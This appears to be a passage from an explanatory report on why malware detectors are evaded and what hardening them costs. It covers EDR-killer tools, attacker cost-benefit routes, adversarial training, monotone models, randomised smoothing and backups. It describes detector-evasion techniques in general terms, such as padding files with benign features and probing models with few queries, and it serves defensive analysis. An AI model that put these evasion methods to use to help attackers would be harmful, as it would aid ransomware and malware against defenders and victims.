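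However, the killer has to start while the security software is still working, so the file scanner may still stop the attack. ESET found that attackers have shifted their efforts to avoid detection into the killers, and that commercial ones often come packed and encrypted. If one is blocked, the affiliate can try another tool. A gang called Warlock has sometimes used dozens of killers in one intrusion. By this stage the affiliate usually has administrator rights and is about to start encrypting, so an alert helps only if someone responds immediately. In the cases behind Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours.

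Nobody has published a good measure of how common EDR killers are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) reports that Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, called disabling EDR before encryption standard practice among leading groups in the second quarter of 2026, but the article gives no percentage. The Center for Internet Security's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), a briefing for American state and local governments, reports that at least eight groups have shared one EDR killer. It describes another, used by Qilin, that carries a list of more than 300 security drivers to disable, but the list doesn't show how often the tool succeeds.

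### Intrusions that leave little to scan

Many intruders begin without any malware. Sophos analysed 661 intrusions that its response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Identity-related causes, such as stolen or guessed passwords, accounted for 67% of them. Attackers exploited a software flaw in only 16%. In 59% of cases the victim had not fully set up multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

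Once inside, the intruders mostly used programs already on the victim's computers. In 66% of cases they moved between machines with Remote Desktop, the standard Windows program for controlling another computer. The intruder in the British schools also relied largely on built-in tools. These programs are harmless and carry Microsoft's signature, so a file scanner finds nothing wrong with them, and only a detector that monitors behaviour can flag how someone uses them. In 29% of Sophos's cases, some of the victim's systems had no protection, so the attacker did not risk detection by security software on those systems.

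Theft without encryption gives a scanner even less to examine. It made up 12.7% of Sophos's cases, the highest share since the company began these reports in 2021. In some of these cases, ransomware groups had already copied the data when defenders stopped them from encrypting it.

These figures probably understate what scanners achieve. If a product blocks a malicious attachment at once, nobody calls in a response team, so the attempt is not among the 661 cases. Malicious files may be rare in the sample partly because scanners stop so many of them.

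Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, gives an even higher figure, with 79% of attacks starting from an identity-based approach. But this equals the sum of four causes in the survey: malicious email (26%), phishing (24%), stolen logins (23%) and password guessing (6%), so it seems to include emails that carried malware, which a file scanner could have caught.

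### Comparing the routes

Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding, brings in an expected payment R if it does, and costs c. It is worth attempting when

pR > c.

A sensible criminal takes the route with the largest pR − c, where p is the chance of success, R is the payoff and c is the cost. If two routes are equally likely to succeed and pay equally well, he takes the cheaper one.

In the hypothetical example below, every route costs the affiliate $2,000 for a stolen login and his own time. Encryption brings him $12,000 on average, counting victims who refuse to pay, which is close to the rough estimate of an affiliate's share in 2025. The EDR killer costs $2,000, but he uses it on ten victims, so it adds $200 to each attack. All figures except the $12,000 are invented.

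| Route | Extra cost | Chance of success | Expected payment if it succeeds | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt without any disguise | $0 | 10% | $12,000 | −$800 |
| Disguise the encrypting program for this victim | $3,000 | 50% | $12,000 | $1,000 |
| Disable the security software first | $200 | 60% | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| Steal data without encrypting | $0 | 80% | $6,000 | $2,800 |

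The affiliate disables the security software and makes a $5,000 profit. If the vendor makes its model so robust that disguising the ransomware costs $6,000, disguising it would lose money, but his profit stays the same because he wasn't using that method.

A very weak model would still change the attacker's choice. If disguising the malware cost $100 and worked 70% of the time, he would earn $6,300 on average and would not bother with a tool that disables the security software. Making the model more robust affects him only until another route becomes more attractive.

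Doubling the cost of a disguise would hurt the criminal only if his other options became less profitable. Suppose the vendor protects its software so well that tools for disabling it work only 20% of the time. Disabling it then earns him $200, so he steals data for $2,800 instead. If victims also stop paying to keep stolen data private, his best choice is the disguise, which earns $1,000. Doubling the cost of the disguise would then cut his profit to the $200 he can still make by disabling the software.

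The routes in the table also affect each other. A scanner that is harder to fool will catch more EDR killers, so these tools will succeed less often and affiliates will have to replace them more often.

### Are EDR killers a compliment to the detectors?

The Center for Internet Security thinks attackers target EDR because it works, and because shrinking profits have made each successful encryption more valuable to them. Criminals would have little reason to buy, build and update more than 100 tools to disable software that didn't hinder them. In the example, if encryption succeeded 90% of the time on an unprotected network, the affiliate would earn $8,800 per attack on average. The EDR product therefore reduces his earnings by $3,800 per attack, even though he can often disable it.

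The popularity of killers is good evidence that the products work, but not that their learned models do. According to ESET, the rapid rewriting of files is the hardest thing to hide, and a hand-written rule can detect that too. A killer disables the rules and the models together, so its use doesn't show which of them the affiliate was worried about.

The less flattering interpretation is that the model's robustness hardly affects whether attacks succeed. Sophos's cases support this, since attackers used much the same tools and methods as in earlier years and succeeded about as often. This is probably right for now about ransomware intrusions run by a person. An affiliate with administrator rights and several tools that disable security software has little need to fool a model that classifies files, so making the model harder to fool would barely hinder them.

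The argument that criminals go around the models is less convincing for malware that spreads without an operator. ESET notes that automated threats stop once a product neutralises them, whereas a person changes tactics. A password stealer that arrives by email usually has nobody to try a second tool, so its success depends much more on whether the scanner recognises it. Ransomware affiliates may later buy the logins it collects. In 42% of its cases, Sophos found that the attacker had used compromised credentials but could not establish how the attacker or their supplier had obtained them. Some of those intrusions may have begun months earlier, when a scanner on an employee's computer missed a disguised file.

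## Which defences make evasion more expensive, and at what price?

Making a model harder to fool does little against a ransomware affiliate who can switch off the software it runs in, but it helps against malware that spreads without an operator. Developers can train the model on altered files, build it so that certain alterations cannot help a file evade detection, or have it vote on many partial views of a file. They can also make the model harder to study, or limit the damage when it fails. Changes to the model itself usually make it less accurate on unaltered files, which are nearly all the files a scanner checks.

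### Training on altered files

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average error on the training files as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for parameters that do well even after an attacker has altered each file in the worst way available to him:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over t in S(x) of ℓ(f_θ(t(x)), y) ].

Here x is a file, y is its correct label, S(x) is the set of changes that leave the program working, and ℓ is a penalty for wrong scores. The attacker tries to solve the inner part, and the defender tries to solve the outer part.

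Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so developers run a particular attack and train the detector on whatever it finds. If GAMMA, the genetic search described earlier, takes five minutes per file, one pass over 100,000 malicious files would take one machine nearly a year. Developers therefore use faster, weaker attacks or alter only the lists of features. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, mention a detector trained on weakened versions of three attacks. They object that the developer has to know in advance what kinds of change attackers will make.

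Evasion can remain easy even after this kind of training, as the toy model from earlier shows. Its ransomware file starts at z = 3 and each harmless feature lowers z by 0.5, so seven additions bring z to −0.5 and the file is classified as harmless. Suppose the developers train the model against an attacker who may add at most ten harmless features. Training might reduce the effect of each feature to −0.25. Ten additions then leave z at 0.5, still malicious, but thirteen bring it to −0.25. The attacker now needs thirteen additions instead of seven, but each takes almost no effort.

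Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found much the same in real detectors. They compared an ordinary neural network with seven hardened versions, all of which classify Android apps by which of 10,000 features each app has. Four of the hardened versions added a second model to detect signs of tampering, two used adversarial training, and one, PAD-SMA, used both. The attacker had full knowledge of every model.

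| Detector | False positive rate | Evaded with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.1% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Four versions with a tampering detector only | 4.3% to 10.6% | 91% to 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with one attack | 6.5% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| Adversarial training with several attacks | 9.6% | 23% | 65% | 97% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 36% | 90% | 95% |

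The tampering detectors were practically useless on their own. Adversarial training helped against small changes. Successful attacks on the version trained on several attacks used a median of 30 changes, up from four. But with no limit on changes, nearly every app evaded detection.

In its developers' tests, none of 15 attacks evaded PAD-SMA more than about 17% of the time, but Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reached 95% with a new attack designed for features that are either present or absent. Older attacks lose much of their effect on such features because they round fractional changes to whole ones. The new attack also evaded the version trained on several attacks 97% of the time, compared with 33% for one older attack. A defence may therefore have a low evasion rate only because the attacks used to test it were weak.

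An attacker who did not know about PAD-SMA's tampering detector succeeded only 3% of the time, so keeping a defence secret can provide more protection than the defence itself.

In a million files, nearly all benign, PAD-SMA would raise about 104,000 false alarms and the ordinary network about 31,000. A vendor could tolerate neither rate and would have to raise both models' detection thresholds, which makes evasion easier. Some of PAD-SMA's apparent robustness may also come from its higher false positive rate, since a model that flags more of everything is harder to evade. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi edited lists of features rather than working apps, so a real attacker might succeed less often than their results suggest.

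### Models that additions cannot fool

A monotone model removes the benefit of adding harmless material altogether. In its simplest form, the model gives each feature i a weight wᵢ that is never negative, and xᵢ is 1 if the file has the feature and 0 if not:

z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

If an attacker only adds features, each new value x′ᵢ is at least as large as xᵢ. The score therefore changes by

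z′ − z = Σ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0,

because no term in the sum is negative. The attacker can add as much as he likes and know every weight, and the file will still look at least as malicious as before. The argument extends to a neural network if all its weights are non-negative and each unit's output never falls when its input rises, because each layer then passes increases on as increases.

Developers can lose the guarantee by giving a network separate outputs for "malicious" and "benign" and comparing the two, as many networks do. Even if all the weights are non-negative, an added feature can then raise the benign output more than the malicious one. Gibert and colleagues report this fault in a supposedly non-negative version of MalConv that was supplied for a contest in evading detectors.

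Monotone models are less accurate because they ignore evidence that a program is harmless. A backup program that reads every file may share many suspicious features with ransomware, but a monotone model cannot count the backup program's trusted signature or help pages in its favour. The developer must either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more malware. A 2018 study at the University of California, Berkeley, trained monotone trees on Windows programs and reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%.

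Microsoft adopted the idea from that study within months and deployed its first monotone models in late 2018. It confirmed that they detected less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it ran the two kinds together. The monotone models were useful against malware such as LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a valid digital signature from a trusted authority. An ordinary model may treat such a signature as evidence that a file is safe, but a monotone model gives it no weight. Microsoft also presented the models as protection against the trick used to evade Cylance, which was to add text from a computer game to malware.

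However, Microsoft uses another model to combine the scores of all its classifiers. The proof covers each monotone model's own score, but it extends to the final verdict only if a benign score from another classifier can never outweigh a monotone model's malicious score in the combining model.

### When the features themselves can fall

The proof also assumes that adding material to a file can only raise its feature values. But some EMBER features are proportions, which added text can lower. If a monotone model treats a high share of some byte value as suspicious, adding text that reduces that share will lower the file's score.

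In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) first picked 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. They then built ERDALT, which learns suitable features from examples of attacks.

If an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer, L, learns combinations of features like this sum. Training pushes it towards L(δ) ≥ 0 for every change δ that the example attacks make to the features. Where this holds, a series of known changes cannot lower L's output, because L is linear and their effects add up. A monotone network then turns that output into a score.

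The test ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had originally detected. The last column gives the share of files that no attack got past the model. A random forest combines the predictions of separately trained decision trees.

| Model | Features | AUC | Files not evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
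| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| ERDALT | combinations of EMBER features | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary random forest | EMBER features that the example attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

With the standard EMBER features, the monotone network was less accurate than the ordinary one and also easier to evade. The choice of features mattered more than the type of model. In the last row, an ordinary forest trained without the features that attacks had lowered beat ERDALT on both measures. The forest has no proof of robustness, but ERDALT's proof also fails once an attacker finds a kind of change that was missing from the examples.

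These scores probably overstate how well all the models resist evasion, because each attack had only 60 seconds per file, whereas GAMMA's full search took about five minutes in the earlier tests. Adversarial training also did well, stopping about 95% of attacks with no loss of AUC, probably because its training examples resembled the test attacks.

### A cheaper monotone model

Herzog and colleagues reduced the drawbacks of this defence in November 2026 with MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. It turns each text string extracted from an app, such as a permission name, into a list of numbers. For each position j in those lists, it keeps only the largest value, rⱼ. The score is b + Σ wⱼrⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0. Adding strings to an app cannot lower any rⱼ, so it cannot lower the score.

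MalConv also keeps only the strongest responses, but its final layer can treat some of them as evidence that a file is benign. MalSets requires non-negative weights in its final layer but not in the network that processes each string, so it is less restricted in what it can learn than a model whose weights must all be non-negative.

MalSets also reads every string, while older detectors use a fixed list of about 10,000. This matters because a monotone model can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any benign app that has all the same features. That problem affected 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with all strings.

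Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 30 later months, adding 400 newly labelled apps to the training data each month. About a tenth of the apps were malicious. The attacker could insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps.

| Type of detector | F1 without the monotone rule | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
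| Linear model (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |

None of five attacks evaded a fully monotone detector. The strongest attack evaded the unrestricted version of MalSets 96.5% of the time when the altered apps were not in its training data. The monotone version of MalSets was slightly more accurate than an unprotected ordinary neural network, so a company using such a network could gain robustness without losing accuracy. However, its F1 was a fifth lower than the unrestricted version's.

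Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much malware is altered. Herzog and colleagues also tested the detectors against an attacker who altered every malicious app, when the detectors could learn from the altered apps that analysts labelled. The unrestricted version's F1 fell to 36.7%, or 30.3% against an attacker who also tried to avoid being selected for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4%. If F1 changed in a straight line between the results with no malware altered and with all of it altered, the two versions would score equally when 55% to 85% of malware was altered. F1 doesn't change in a straight line, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that a company choosing a single model would often do better with the unrestricted one.

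The guarantee covers only added features. An attacker can still remove malicious features or disguise them from the software that extracts the strings. Renaming a component, for example, removes one string and adds another. An attacker could also poison the next round of training by adding malicious features to benign apps. On Windows, the guarantee would not cover packing, an old technique that hides most of the original program.

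### Voting over partial views

Randomised smoothing covers every kind of edit, including removals, but only up to a certain size. The detector makes many damaged copies of a file, classifies each one, and uses the majority result. A small change by the attacker is missing from many of the copies, so it can influence only some of the results.

In Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, the damage consists of deleting bytes at random. Let q be the chance of deleting any given byte, and let μ be the share of copies that the model calls malicious. If the attacker changes r bytes, a fraction qʳ of the copies contain none of them. At worst he wins all the other votes, so the share of malicious votes is still at least

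μ − (1 − qʳ).

The file keeps its malicious verdict as long as this is at least one half. The result is a certificate that no change of up to r bytes will alter the verdict for that particular file. Because the detector estimates μ from a limited number of copies, the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, even a unanimous vote can certify a change of at most 138 bytes. Huang and colleagues measured a median of 137, almost the maximum. Accuracy on ordinary files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an undefended MalConv. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but cut accuracy to 83.7%. The trade-off was worse on a second collection of files, where accuracy was 86.9% and the certificate covered only 68 bytes. Certifying a file also takes around a thousand runs of the model.

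A certificate that covers changes of about a hundred bytes would be useful against someone trying to break a signature, since Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches from one commercial set of YARA rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But attacks on learned models make far larger changes. The GAMMA attack added between 356 KB and 1,227 KB on average, thousands of times more than the certificate covers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues more generally that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small, so guarantees about small changes miss the most likely attacks.

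Smoothing can help beyond the certified limit, but without a guarantee. Huang and colleagues' model resisted four of six published attacks better than the undefended model did, although four of the six attacks made changes well outside the certified range.

Gibert and colleagues tried to adapt the method to malware by cutting the file into consecutive chunks and giving each chunk one vote. Suppose that 80 of 100 chunks look malicious and 20 benign, and that ties count as malicious. An attacker who inserts new chunks must add 61 benign ones to have the file classified as benign. An attacker who overwrites existing chunks needs only 31, because each changed chunk removes a malicious vote and adds a benign one. The robustness they certify is slightly lower than this, because an overwritten stretch can straddle two chunks.

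This limit grows with the file, which suits malware much better than a fixed number of bytes. But even a unanimous vote can't protect a file against additions larger than itself, and an attacker can easily add 1,200 KB to a 300 KB program. The majority rule can also fail without a clever attack when a criminal hides a small malicious routine in a large legitimate program, because most of the chunks really are harmless.

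*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to EMBER features instead of bytes. The detector takes 50 votes, each with a fifth of the feature groups blanked out and noise added to some of the rest. The certificate covers changes to the list of features up to a set size. That size is hard to translate into a limit on an attacker's changes to the file, since inserting one section can shift hundreds of features at once.

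### Making the model harder to study

Vendors can also make evasion harder without changing the model. Microsoft keeps many of its models on servers where it can see attackers testing them, and Google adds a secret key to its file-type model.

Secrecy offers limited protection because attackers can often guess which features a model uses. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018) describes attackers who worked out the main features of a Microsoft model, including the time, the amount of traffic and the digital certificate, and sent fake traffic to match. Microsoft responded by adding models that used other features and filtered out the fake traffic. According to Microsoft, Holly Stewart, a research lead at the company, called diversity among models the key to resisting tampering. Fooling many different models at once is harder, though an attacker can prepare by training several substitute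 models.

Limiting queries is awkward in practice. GAMMA got most files past the tree model with only 30 queries each, so a useful limit would have to be very low, but an ordinary company may scan thousands of new files a day. It makes more sense to look for one customer submitting many slightly different versions of the same program. Neither measure works on a scanner that runs on the criminal's own computer, because he can disconnect it from the internet.

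Fast updates leave attackers with fewer victims over whom to spread their costs, as in the Bad Rabbit case. They work better against particular files than against techniques, and seven months of updates made little difference in the tests of commercial scanners. Frequent updates also leave less time to check for false alarms and poisoned labels.

### Protecting the software and the data

Tamper protection is meant to stop an intruder with administrator rights from shutting down the security software. Vendors can also block drivers with known flaws, which more than half of EDR killers rely on. But some legitimate hardware or older software may need a blocked driver, and an attacker can look for a flawed driver that nobody has listed yet.

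In the invented example of the ransomware affiliate, a less reliable killer cut his best available profit, whereas a costlier disguise did not.

Backups work on the size of the payment. Suppose, in the same example, that enough companies can restore their own files to halve the average payment for encryption, from $12,000 to $6,000. Disabling the security software and encrypting then earns the affiliate

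0.6 × $6,000 − $2,200 = $1,400,

and he does better to steal data for $2,800. One company's backups will not deter him, because he seldom knows about them in advance, but they still save that company from having to buy a key. They have to be out of reach of an intruder with administrator rights, and someone has to test that they can be restored.

### What each side pays

| Defence | What the attacker must do | What the defender gives up |
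|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Make more changes, or changes of a new kind | Two to three times as many false alarms in the Android tests, and slow training |
| Monotone model | Remove or hide malicious features | A fifth of F1 for MalSets, more for most older designs |
| Smoothing by deleting bytes | Change more than about 140 bytes | 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, and about 1,000 model runs per certificate |
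| Secret models and query monitoring | Build substitutes, or test where the vendor can see | A constant connection, and outside scrutiny of the model |
| Fast updates | Produce new versions more often | Time to check labels and false alarms |
| Tamper protection | Find another way to disable the software | Compatibility with some drivers |
| Backups | Depend on stolen data for leverage | Storage and regular recovery tests |

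Most of the accuracy losses in the table are for a hardened model that replaces the ordinary one. Microsoft avoided much of that loss by keeping both. If the extra model can block files but not clear them, the product still catches everything it caught before, and the only drawbacks are more computing time and more false alarms. OBELISK's most robust version worked on the same principle. A monotone model suits this role particularly well because it is strong against the easiest attack, adding harmless material, and the other model can catch the ordinary malware it misses.

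The vendor still has to set the extra model's threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, so some altered malware will score below it. But an attacker can't push a file below that threshold by adding text. He has to change the malicious part of the program, which takes more skill and is more likely to break it. A developer with the source code can make the change once for all his affiliates, but someone who bought a finished password stealer usually can't, and has to pay for a crypting service instead.
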